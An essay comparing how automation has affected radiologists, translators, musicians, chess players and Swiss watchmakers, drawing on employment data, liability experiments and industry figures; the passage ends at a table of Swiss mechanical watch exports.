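Checking the software's findings takes longer than it sounds because many of them can be false alarms. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, gives figures from Aidoc, whose software looks for 14 conditions in one CT scan. For 11 newly approved conditions, Aidoc says its software detects 97 percent of true cases and correctly clears 98 percent of patients without the condition. If one of these conditions is present in 10 of every 1,000 scans, the software will flag all or nearly all of the 10, but it will also flag about 20 of the 990 patients without the condition, so about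 two out of three alarms will be false. If the errors for the 11 conditions are independent, about one in five patients with none of them will get at least one false alarm.

Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that AI tools can slow radiologists down, because somebody has to check whether each detection is real (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Langlotz also says that software that is better on average than a skilled radiologist will still make some mistakes that a person would not (*AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, Knowable Magazine).

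Software that writes the report saves more time. Jeff Chang, who used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, founded a company whose software drafts the conclusions section and saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift. In a ten-hour shift, that lets one doctor read about 11 percent more scans, which is less than half the growth in caseloads since 2018. Aidoc is now testing a tool that drafts the whole report. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the company tested it on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Independent specialists judged the reports without knowing which had been written with the tool. Aidoc published the results itself, and the tool is still investigational.

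### Why radiologists kept their work

For most of the decade the tools were too narrow to replace anyone. By March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,524 medical devices that use AI, 76 percent of them for radiology, but earlier tools usually looked for a single finding. A hospital that bought one to find bleeding in the brain still needed a doctor to notice a tumour or fracture on the same scan. This explanation was strong in 2020 but is much weaker now that one program looks for 14 conditions and another drafts the report.

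The tools can also perform worse in a new hospital whose scanners and patients differ from those in the training data. The review *Radiologist burnout* says that current algorithms struggle with poor-quality images, unusual patterns and rare lesions. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, acknowledges in VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026) that even the best model's performance can shift outside a study. Muff had a reason to stress the problem because he was promoting a monitoring system, but his company also sells the model and so has good reason to play the problem down.

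A third reason is that demand for imaging has grown. Populations are ageing, more Americans have health insurance, and faster scanning has made imaging cheaper. Some of the speed comes from AI, so AI has probably created some of the work that radiologists now do.

The rules also keep doctors involved. Only a licensed doctor may practise medicine. In the United States, the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, so a hospital would lose that payment if it let software read the scans alone to save doctors' time.

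Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, offers a more general explanation, which he limits to AI that cannot do the whole job. Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, so automating it lets the doctor spend more time on the others. That may be happening, but growing caseloads suggest that radiologists have spent much of the saved time reading more scans.

### Blame when the doctor and the software disagree

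In a survey of breast imaging specialists, 52 percent named fear of a malpractice lawsuit as a source of stress. The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who explains that these cases are hard to defend because jurors can see an abnormality once someone has pointed it out, and they find it hard to excuse a trained specialist who missed it. Some hospitals now keep the software's marks on the stored images, where a patient's lawyer can find them.

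Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how much these marks matter. In their experiment, described in the university's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about two patients, one whose radiologist had missed a brain bleed and one whose radiologist had missed a chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether jurors learned how often the AI was wrong. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

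| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears were wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist did not | nearly 75% |

A radiologist who misses something is therefore in a worse legal position if the software found it than if there had been no software. In 2026 the same group tested a variation, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. All 282 participants read that the AI had flagged the brain bleed and that the radiologist had disagreed. Nearly 75 percent found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also read it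 before seeing the AI's result. Hospitals can reduce the legal risk by having radiologists read every scan twice, but that uses up the time the software was meant to save.

The effect extends beyond American jurors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. American adults, for instance, rated accepting it 5.45 out of 7 on average and rejecting it 4.74. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting it got about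 the same rating.

These cases are hypothetical, and real jurors hear days of testimony. But mock jurors consistently penalized doctors who overruled the software and turned out to be wrong. Grayson Baird, one of the Brown researchers, expects radiologists to respond by agreeing with the software even when they doubt it, which means more follow-up scans for healthy patients. Those scans would add to demand for radiology.

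Malpractice liability is a weaker explanation for why radiologists still have jobs. All of these experiments included a doctor, so none shows how jurors would treat a hospital that used software alone. If jurors blamed that hospital less than they blame a doctor who disagrees with the software, liability would be a reason to remove the doctor.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

In Europe, software has begun to read some scans alone. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit got European clearance for ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays without a radiologist, according to *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. Vara received a European certificate for breast screening in September 2026. Its software may report mammograms that it classifies as clearly normal on its own, but at least one radiologist has to read each of the others, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s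 first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The certificate covers routine screening but not women with symptoms.

The software could save radiologists many readings, because about 97 percent of screening mammograms are normal. Two radiologists now read each mammogram, so 1,000 mammograms require 2,000 readings. If the software cleared 600 of them on its own, 800 readings would remain if two radiologists read each of the others, or 400 if only one did.

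The approval came from a "notified body", an organisation that European governments authorise to assess medical devices, but Vara hasn't said which one. Vara credits the approval to its monitoring system, which tracks cancer detection rates, recall rates and equipment changes at each site. If the numbers fall outside set limits, the system returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara presents the system as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require of medical devices from August 2028.

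The evidence is less direct than the certificate suggests. Vara relies on a study of 463,094 women at 12 German sites, in which radiologists who used its software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 among those who didn't. In the study, the software supported two human readers and was not tested alone. Radiologists also chose when to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

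A certificate doesn't oblige anyone to use the software. National guidelines govern its use, and some prohibit it. Vara's announcement doesn't cover insurance, or who would pay if the software cleared a mammogram that showed a cancer. Radiologists disagree about liability. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, 41 percent expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41 percent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

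The United States approved an autonomous diagnostic tool earlier, but in a different field. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in primary care clinics, without a clinician interpreting the result.

### Machine translation and translators' jobs

The case for translators' resilience once looked as good as the case for radiologists'. Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024) asked why there were still so many translators when the language app Duolingo was already cutting them. Translators had also competed with good software for years. Google developed the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, for machine translation in 2017, according to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*.

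The most careful study of the effect on jobs is *Lost in translation* (2025), by Carl Benedikt Frey, co-author of the 2013 forecast of computerisation, and Pedro Llanos-Paredes. It relies on regional differences in US adoption of Google Translate after it became a mobile app in 2010. The study measures adoption in 695 local labour markets by local interest in Google Translate, and compares it with the change in the number of translators and interpreters.

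Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that where adoption of Google Translate was higher, employment of translators fell relative to other places, and employers advertised fewer jobs requiring Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German. Places with more immigrants or more trade might use Google Translate more and also have different trends in translation work, so the researchers used an instrumental variable, which affects how much a place uses Google Translate but should have no other effect on translators' jobs. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none.

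In an essay on the study, Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have existed without machine translation between 2010 and 2023. That is a large number for an occupation that had a little over 50,000 interpreters and translators on payrolls in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These were not dismissals. The occupation grew more slowly than it otherwise would have, and most of the people affected were those who never became translators.

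The total is also uncertain because it comes from comparing places with each other. Written translation can be done remotely, so a company in Chicago that stops paying for it may take work from a translator in Oregon. The comparison would miss some of that loss, along with any loss that affected every place equally. The figures also combine translators with interpreters, who often have to be in the room. The period ends in 2023, before ChatGPT had much time to affect employment.

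Freelance platforms give some evidence for the later period. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a study by Yilmaz and colleagues, who compared language pairs before and after Google improved its translation of each and found that clients bought 13 to 20 percent fewer routine translations. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compared translators with similar freelancers in construction design and found that translators' jobs fell by 9 percent after the release of ChatGPT. Advertisements for new translation projects fell by almost 50 percent in the two years after that release, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. This figure has no comparison group, so some of the fall may reflect a general decline in work on these platforms.

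The Financial Times reports that the number of American translators and interpreters working as employees has also fallen markedly in the last five years, after growth nearly stopped around 2010. Their share of US employment is almost 20 percent below its peak, and their typical pay is now consistently below the national average for the first time.

### From translating to correcting

Many translators who still have work no longer translate the text themselves. Agencies run it through software and pay a freelancer to correct the result, a process the industry calls machine translation post-editing. Kent State University's *Is AI Replacing Translators?* cites a 2024 industry report that describes post-editing as the dominant way of producing translations.

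Agencies cut their rates because they expect correcting to be quicker. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency used to pay $5 per minute of video and now pays $1.50. To earn the same per hour, he would have to work more than three times as fast. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, reported cuts of about 50 percent in per-word rates.

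Correcting a machine translation isn't reliably quicker than translating from scratch, at least for people who do it properly. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, has to read the original and the machine's version side by side and question both, which he says is two or three times harder than translating. Experienced translators are refusing the work and less experienced ones are taking it. Some companies no longer pay for correction because they are satisfied with the software's output.

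Radiologists still make the diagnosis, and the software mostly gives them something more to check, whereas translation software makes the choices that translators enjoyed making and leaves them to correct its output. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes better prospects for linguists who understand the technology, with a growing range of jobs in the language industry that includes managing terminology and preparing training data. Some of the decline in translators is therefore probably due to changed job titles, as happened with some bank tellers.

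### Where human translators remain

A January 2026 CNN report, which Taiwan's National Immigration Agency summarised, found that organisations had first automated news summaries, customer service replies and internal messages. Experts told CNN that people remained essential in law, health care, diplomacy and culture.

Human translators' role is most clearly protected for official documents. In countries such as Germany and Spain, authorities generally want translations of foreign birth certificates and court papers to be stamped by a sworn translator, whom a court or ministry has authorised and who vouches for their accuracy. This rule requires a person to take responsibility for the translation, so it doesn't stop the translator from starting with a machine draft. American immigration authorities don't require a licence and only ask translators to certify that the translation is complete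 and that they are competent.

Courts and hospitals mainly need interpreters, who work with speech. A 1978 US law set up certification for interpreters in federal courts. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring a qualified human translator to review machine translations of critical texts, such as those on which a patient's rights depend. These rules cover a small part of the market and don't apply to subtitles, manuals or websites.

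Literary translators have no legal protection from automation and depend on the preferences of publishers and readers. Latin American Literature Today's *Are Translators Necessary?* (2025) says many translators had assumed that the style and emotion of literary work would keep AI out, and compares their situation to that of the skilled mechanics replaced by Henry Ford's assembly line. The French translator Yoann Gentric ran the same line of a novel through the translation program DeepL in 2022 and 2026. The 2022 version was absurdly repetitive. The 2026 version still added a verb that spoiled the style, but it used three different words that sounded good together.

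### What explains the difference

Errors in radiology can kill, and somebody is usually held liable for them. A wrong subtitle briefly confuses a viewer and costs the agency nothing. This difference fits most of the evidence, but agencies also halved their rates for legal and financial texts, where mistakes can be expensive. Regulators have also approved software to clear mammograms on its own, although a missed cancer is about as serious as an error can be. If screening programmes use it widely, the severity of errors will look like a reason for more testing and monitoring rather than for keeping a person.

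The most obvious difference is that radiologists need a licence and translators don't. An agency can therefore replace a translator whenever it likes. But the licence and Medicare's billing rule guarantee only that a doctor reads each scan, not how long the reading takes. If software cut the average reading from four minutes to one, hospitals would need four times as many scans to keep all their radiologists, even if the rules didn't change. If American radiology jobs fell while Medicare's rule stayed the same, that would show that the licence protects the requirement for a doctor's sign-off more than it protects radiologists' jobs.

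Demand grew in both fields, though only radiologists gained from it. Frey reports that revenue in the US translation industry rose 10 percent, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, while consumer prices rose about 18 percent. Real spending therefore fell even though people translated far more text, because software did most of the extra translation at almost no cost. In radiology, each extra scan still takes some of a doctor's time, but the extra work may not become jobs. British hospitals doubled their hiring freezes in a year when complex imaging grew by 9 percent.

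Buyers' ability to judge quality explains less of the difference between translation and radiology than it seems to. Most people who commission a translation can't read the result and may accept a poor one without knowing it. But patients can't judge a radiologist's report either, and hospitals can check software against later diagnoses, which ought to make radiology easier to automate. The companies that dropped post-editing may be missing errors, or the translations may be good enough. Blind comparisons by bilingual readers could show which.

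How much of the job software could finish best explains the difference in timing. Since Google Translate appeared in 2006, anyone has been able to get a complete translation. The early ones were bad, but clients who didn't need a good one stopped paying translators. Until recently, a hospital couldn't get a complete radiology report of any quality from a machine, so it couldn't pay a doctor half the usual fee to correct one. Tools that draft whole reports are now close to the market. If this explanation is right, fees for reading scans will fall before the number of radiologists does, as happened with translators' rates per word. Chang says that American fees per study are already falling, though the decline began before such tools existed.

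## Musicians and chess players

People pay to watch pianists and chess grandmasters work, which they don't do for radiologists or translators. Most of them know that a machine could play the same notes or find better moves. Machines have played music without a musician since the 1890s, and a computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, so there has been time to see how far an audience's wish to watch a person protects jobs. Musicians are the more revealing case because thousands of them worked for audiences who turned out not to mind losing them.

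### The player piano and the phonograph

Edwin Votey's player piano of 1895 read music from holes in a roll of paper. Air moving through the holes worked levers that pressed the keys, and a person only had to pump the pedals. A 1909 advertisement, quoted in Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*, promised music "without the least preparatory study". The composer John Philip Sousa had warned in 1906 that player pianos and phonographs would make children "indifferent to practice".

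Concert pianists and music teachers kept their jobs after the player piano arrived, and it created some new ones for people who recorded and punched the rolls. At home, it mostly replaced unpaid players. According to Musicology Now, an American Musicological Society site, it relieved many women of the duty to entertain the household, but it also let cinemas accompany films with fewer musicians.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1908 that piano rolls were parts of a machine and not copies of the music, so their makers owed composers nothing. Congress changed the law a year later and required royalties on rolls and records. Those royalties went to the owners of the compositions, and musicians who lost work to the machines got no share.

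In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, economist Adam Ozimek argues that demand for human service will outlast automation. He opens with the player piano, which has almost vanished while hotels and bars still hire pianists. But the player piano also lost to the phonograph and the radio. Hotel pianists compete mainly with recordings, which provide the music in most hotel lobbies. Ozimek accepts that recorded music has been the greater threat to live musicians.

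### Cinema orchestras

Recorded sound hurt musicians most in cinemas. *Musicians vs. the Talkies* (2010), a history in *Allegro*, the magazine of New York's musicians' union, reports that about 22,000 musicians were accompanying silent films in the United States by 1926, and that they made up a fifth of the American Federation of Musicians. The share would be about one in seven if the federation had 158,000 members, the figure given in *Synthetic Music*, a 1928 newspaper report in Papers Past.

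*The Jazz Singer*, the first full-length film with synchronized singing and dialogue, opened in 1927. Sound equipment cost a cinema between $9,000 and $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost nearly $50,000 a year. An owner who dismissed an orchestra of that size would recover the cost of the equipment in two to four months. The Empire State Building's managers expected their automatic elevators to take up to five years to pay for themselves.

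The change was correspondingly fast. In November 1928, Variety (1928) listed 19 cinemas in and around New York where the Loew chain had dropped its musicians and organists. Most of the players were still out of work, and Variety described them as amazed at how suddenly they had lost their jobs.

Estimates of how many musicians lost their jobs vary. Black Gate's *A Robot Has No Soul* (2018) gives 5,000 jobless union members. The federation's president, Joseph Weber, put the number at 10,000 in an interview reported in Time's *Weber v. Robots*. Allegro reports that most of the 22,000 lost their jobs within two years, which would mean more than 11,000.

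Strikes by cinema musicians only briefly delayed layoffs. In St. Louis in 1927, musicians got seven weeks' full pay for sitting through films that already had recorded music. Some cinemas elsewhere paid orchestras to play for 90 seconds between shows. Walkouts in Chicago, Seattle and other cities failed to stop the layoffs.

The federation then taxed its members 2 percent to pay for a publicity campaign against "canned music". In 1930 it set up the Music Defense League, which spent over $500,000 on advertisements, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. The advertisements ran in 617 newspapers in the United States and Canada. One showed a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. Readers could send in a form to join the league, which claimed almost 1.8 million sign-ups. Black Gate remarks that the money would have done more good if it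 had been given to the 5,000 musicians, at $100 each.

Signing a form cost nothing, and the public kept buying tickets. Weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930. Talking films were a new attraction, so the rise isn't a clean test of whether people missed the orchestras. But anyone who missed live music badly enough could have stayed away, and few did. Audiences in small towns also got better music, because their cinemas had never been able to afford more than a few players.

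New York's local union tried once more in 1936, with a boycott and picket lines. The federation's convention refused to support it in 1937, and the local gave up that July. In 1942 the federation banned its members from making records. Over the next two years it won a royalty on record sales that paid for free live concerts, but it didn't get the cinema jobs back.

### Are there more musicians than ever?

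Ozimek reports that more than 200,000 people in the United States work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850. A reader commented on the essay that since 1900 the population has grown more than four and a half times and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are about half as many musicians per person.

The table uses U.S. Census Bureau counts for 1900 to 1950. The 2023 figure comes from the National Endowment for the Arts' *Who Are the Artists?* (2025), which is based on a census survey. The last column divides each count by the population.

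| Year | Musicians | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 92,000 | 121 |
| 1910 | 139,000 | 151 |
| 1920 | 130,000 | 123 |
| 1930 | 165,000 | 134 |
| 1940 | 167,000 | 126 |
| 1950 | 166,000 | 110 |
| 2023 | 230,000 | 69 |

These figures fit Ozimek's claim of a record. They also fit the reader's objection, since the number per head fell by 43 percent between 1900 and 2023. The loss of the cinema jobs hardly shows in the figures, partly because they include people who were out of work.

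The comparison per head has a serious flaw, however, because the older counts include music teachers and the 2023 figure does not. Of the 92,174 people counted in 1900, 52,359 were women, according to Chest of Books' *Population At Least 10 Years Of Age*, and many of them probably taught the piano. If all the women had been teachers and all the men performers, there would have been only 52 performers per 100,000 people in 1900, and the number per head would have risen by a third since then. The true change must lie between that rise and the 43 percent fall. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics 1870-1930* also warns that occupation figures from before 1910 are often only roughly comparable with later ones, which weakens any claim going back to 1850.

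The recent trend is flat at best. The National Endowment for the Arts counted 225,000 musicians in 2019 and 206,000 in 2021, so much of the rise to 230,000 was a recovery from the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Musicians and Singers*, which counts jobs instead of people and leaves out composers, lists 169,800 jobs for 2024. This is about 9 percent below the bureau's 2018 count of 187,600, and the bureau projects 1 percent growth over the next ten years.

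### Where musicians work and what they earn

Ozimek's examples are bar bands and hotel pianists, but religious and civic organisations, mostly churches, employ the most musicians, with 35 percent of the jobs. Performing arts companies and similar businesses account for 14 percent. Another 47 percent of musicians are self-employed, which would include most bar bands. The Bureau expects interest in live music to support demand, but falling church participation and smaller classical audiences to limit it. Churches could have replaced their organists and choirs with recordings decades ago, but most didn't, presumably because the singing is part of the worship.

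Hourly pay looks good. Musicians with an employer earned a median of $42.45 an hour in 2024, against $23.80 for all workers. Annual earnings are much less impressive, because many musicians can't get enough hours. The National Endowment for the Arts' *What Are the Earnings for Artists and Other Cultural Workers?* (2025) gives these medians for 2023:

| | Musicians | All workers |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time | $53,910 | $61,170 |
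| Part-time | $16,200 | $19,330 |

According to the National Endowment for the Arts' *What is the Labor Market Status of Artists and Other Cultural Workers?* (2024), 57 percent of performers, a group that includes actors and dancers, work full time, compared with 81 percent of the whole labour force. At $42.45 an hour, a part-time musician would earn $16,200 in about 380 hours, or seven hours a week. This estimate is rough because the hourly figure excludes the self-employed and practice is unpaid. These figures also leave out tens of thousands of people who play for money alongside another main job, probably including many of the bands in Ozimek's bars. People do pay for live music, but it provides a full living for far fewer musicians than the headcount suggests.

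### AI-generated music

Software can now produce a finished song from a written description. Suno, one of the leading companies, reported two million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual revenue in February 2026. Many of its users are amateurs who would never have hired a musician, but Suno advertises its premium product as removing "the need to hire session musicians for missing parts". Record companies sued Suno for training on their recordings without permission. Warner settled in November 2025, while Universal and Sony continued their lawsuits.

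By July 2026, AI-generated tracks made up more than half of new uploads to the French streaming service Deezer, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026). Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (2026) reports that they had no great effect on what people streamed. Deezer is partly responsible for that. It has kept more than 42 million such tracks out of its recommendations, according to the company's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), and it plans to let listeners exclude them from searches too. A service that recommended them freely might have very different streaming figures.

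Many listeners say they care whether music is AI-generated but can't tell when it is. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026), published by Deezer, polled 9,000 people in eight countries. It found that 80 percent wanted labels on AI music and 69 percent thought fully generated songs threatened artists' livelihoods. Among streaming users, 74 percent believed they had no such songs in their playlists. Deezer's own data showed that 57 percent had some, though one song may be enough to count.

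Musicians who write to order are the most exposed to automation. Christopher White, a music theorist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Scientific American that most jobs writing advertising jingles and podcast themes will probably disappear, and that AI might make live performance more attractive. The Financial Times' *Classical music has survived for centuries. Will AI kill it?* quotes a similar view, that concert works are "more insulated" than music for films, games and advertising, which people hear in the background.

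Employment figures don't yet show such losses. Gallup found that between 2017 and 2024, pay followed similar trends in artistic occupations highly exposed to AI and in less exposed ones, though employment grew a little more slowly in some of the highly exposed occupations in 2023. But the figures cover all kinds of artists and end before Suno reached its present size. Employment figures also still count someone who has lost half of her commissions as a composer.

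### Deep Blue and the human-computer teams

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov had won their first match a year earlier, and one narrow defeat did not settle whether computers were stronger than the best human players. By 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, without losing a game, it was hard to dispute that they were.

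For some years, a person and a computer together could beat either one alone at chess. Kasparov promoted the idea in 1998 by playing Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a computer beside each player. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at fast chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers removed his advantage in calculation. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any kind of help, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust in which position. Programs of that time calculated very well but often misjudged long-term plans, so people could still improve on their play.

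Economists took these teams as a model for working with AI, but the advantage didn't last. Programs became better at the judgements that people had been supplying, and by the late 2010s a player who overruled the computer was more likely to spoil the move than improve it. The closest remaining thing to a contest between human-computer teams is correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and the main federation allows computers. Nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so it is hard to see any contribution from the people.

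The partnership between chess players and computers lasted between ten and twenty years. Radiologists who check software are in a similar position now, but their contribution may last longer because hospitals change in ways that a chessboard doesn't. Radiologists need to add something to the software's result to keep their role, whereas chess players kept their audience without adding anything to the computer's.

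### Chess since the computers won

The number of people playing chess has grown greatly. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022, though many of those accounts are inactive. Most of the growth came after 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, a television drama about a chess prodigy became a hit, and strong players began streaming their games. Computers helped in small ways, by giving amateurs free analysis and by providing evaluations that show broadcast viewers who is winning.

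The prize fund for the world championship match has shrunk. It was $3 million in 1990, seven years before Deep Blue's victory, and $2.5 million in 2024, worth about a third as much after inflation. There is now more money elsewhere, especially in online and fast chess, where the 2025 Esports World Cup offered $1.5 million.

There are roughly 2,000 chess grandmasters, and the usual guess, which rests on no proper survey, is that only a few dozen players can live on prizes and appearance fees. The others teach, write, stream, play for clubs or have another job. A million viewers can watch the same two players at once, while a bar band reaches only the people in the bar, so other bars need their own bands. This is a large part of why live music supports far more jobs than chess does.

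Chess organisers have to work to stop players from getting help from computers. The best programs have ratings around 3,600 and the best people around 2,850. The standard rating formula gives a player who is D points weaker an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game. A gap of 750 points gives the weaker player a little over one point in a hundred games, although the two rating lists aren't directly comparable. A player who secretly uses a program on a phone can therefore ruin a tournament. In 2019 officials at a tournament in Strasbourg caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis with a phone in the toilet, and the international federation FIDE banned him for six years and took away his title.

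Tournaments now ban phones, scan players for electronic devices and often delay the broadcast of moves, so that nobody outside can send help in time. Statisticians also compare players' moves with a computer's choices. These methods can raise suspicions without settling them. In 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, left a St. Louis tournament after losing to Hans Niemann and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted having cheated online as a teenager but denied ever cheating at the board, and no proof emerged that he had. Cardiff Garcia, who hosts the podcast in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), points out that such scandals happen because the audience wants to know what a person can do without a machine.

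### Music as an input and performance for its own sake

Cinema musicians accompanied films that audiences had come to see, so when a cheaper source of music appeared, owners could switch without losing customers. Concertgoers and chess fans come to watch people perform, so replacing the performers removes what they paid for. The economist Daniel Susskind counts this kind of preference among the limits on automation.

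To be useful, the distinction must apply before we know which jobs survive. We can apply it by asking whether customers would still want the product after learning that a machine had made it. By that test, jingles and background music are at risk and recitals are not. Hotel pianists are harder to classify, because the hotel pays them to play both for guests who listen and for guests who only want background music. Recorded songs are also mixed, because some listeners follow an artist and others just want something to play while they cook.

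Even where people want a human performer, they need some way to know they are getting one. In a bar they can see who is playing, but chess organisers need scanners and statisticians to detect computer assistance, and Deezer needs software to detect AI-generated songs. If that software stops working, recording musicians could lose listeners who prefer human performers.

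## Watchmakers, gondoliers and lamplighters

Concertgoers pay to watch a person perform, but some buyers pay for an outdated method. A mechanical watch keeps worse time than a quartz watch that costs a few dollars, a gondola is slower than a motorboat, and a gas street lamp needs a visit every fortnight. Better technology replaced all three for most purposes decades ago, and the age of the method is much of the attraction for the remaining customers. Collectors pay for the watches, tourists for the gondola rides, and taxpayers for many of the lamps.

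### Why quartz won

Every watch needs something that moves back and forth at a steady rate, and a way of counting the movements. In a mechanical watch, a coiled spring drives a set of gears, and a part called the escapement lets the gears advance one step each time a small balance wheel swings. The wheel of a typical modern watch swings back and forth four times a second. Gravity, temperature, knocks and ageing oil change its rate, so somebody skilled has to adjust it.

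In a quartz watch, a battery makes a sliver of crystal vibrate 32,768 times a second, and a chip halves that number fifteen times to get one pulse per second. An ordinary quartz watch gains or loses about 15 seconds a month, while a mechanical watch can be off by several seconds a day and still earn a Swiss chronometer certificate. According to the essay in the magazine Works in Progress, quartz timekeeping began with a room-sized clock that Bell Labs built in 1927, which Seiko and others later shrank.

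The first quartz wristwatch went on sale in 1969. Ryan Raffaelli of Harvard Business School reports in *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field* (2013) that quartz prices fell by a factor of 100 during the 1970s. Quartz watches had fewer parts and didn't need a craftsman to regulate them. Swiss engineers had developed quartz watches too, but Swiss companies had little interest in rebuilding their factories to mass-produce them, and many watchmakers thought quartz was beneath them.

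Employment in Swiss watchmaking fell from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985, according to Commoncog's *How Swatch Saved the Swiss Watch Industry From The Quartz Crisis*. Output fell from 96 million watches in 1974 to 45 million in 1983. About 60 percent of the watchmaking companies in the Jura mountains, the centre of the industry, disappeared.

Quartz was only one cause. The historian Donzé notes that Japanese companies began expanding in the second half of the 1960s by mass-producing good mechanical watches, before they had quartz ones to sell. The Swiss franc also more than doubled against the dollar during the 1970s, which made Swiss watches more expensive abroad. Some of these jobs would probably have disappeared even without the quartz watch.

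### From precision to status

The recovery began in 1983, when the Swiss group SMH launched the Swatch, a plastic quartz watch with 55 percent fewer parts than a typical mechanical one and production costs 80 percent lower. SMH sold it as a fashion accessory, cheap enough for people to own several. Its success gave the industry money, confidence and a working distribution system, and from about 1990 companies put some of these resources into mechanical watches, which they now sold as luxury goods. Patek Philippe, for instance, told buyers that they were only looking after a watch for the next generation.

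Raffaelli documented the change using 700 advertisements that Swiss companies placed in watch magazines between 1970 and 2008. He recorded whether each one mentioned a mechanical or a quartz movement and what it claimed about the watch. Mechanical movements appeared in 44 percent of the advertisements before 1983, 8 percent in 1984 and 78 percent in 2006.

| Share of advertisements that claimed | 1970–1982 | 1983–1989 | 1990–2008 |
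|---|---|---|---|
| Status or exclusivity | 18% | 29% | 57% |
| Fashion | 18% | 49% | 24% |
| Usefulness | 71% | 59% | 64% |

The companies also mentioned their founding year more often, in 28 percent of advertisements after 1990 compared with 5 percent before 1983. Raffaelli quotes a historian who writes that makers "completely abandoned" arguments about precision. But the table suggests that they kept praising what their watches could do, because claims of usefulness fell only slightly and the fall was not statistically significant. The historian and the table may both be right, since those claims cover more than accuracy.

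Advertisements are better evidence of how companies wanted people to see their watches than of why people bought them. In 2008 no Swiss advertisement in the sample described its watch as quartz, although about five in six of the watches the country produced were quartz. The companies may also have been following their customers, who were getting richer, especially in Asia. *Technology Reemergence* (Raffaelli, 2019) presents the case as an exception to the usual theory that a better design permanently replaces an older one. To show that the new image caused the recovery, Raffaelli would need to compare the Swiss industry with one that tried the same thing and failed.

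### Fewer watches and more jobs

The next table shows how far the change has gone. The 2008 figures are Raffaelli's. Those for 2018 and 2024 come from the Federation of the Swiss Watch Industry's *Swiss watch exports* (2025), and those for 2025 from HoroStat's *Swiss Watch Export Statistics* (2026), which compiles the federation's data. The prices are what exporters charge, before the retailer's markup.

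| Year | Mechanical watches | Share of all Swiss watches | Share of value | Average export price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4.3 million | 16.5% | over 70% | $2,612 |
| 2018 | 7.5 million | 32% | 82% | 2,172 francs |
| 2024 | 5.4 million | 35% | 86% | 3,954 francs |
| 2025 | 5.2 million | 36% | 86% | 4,011 francs |

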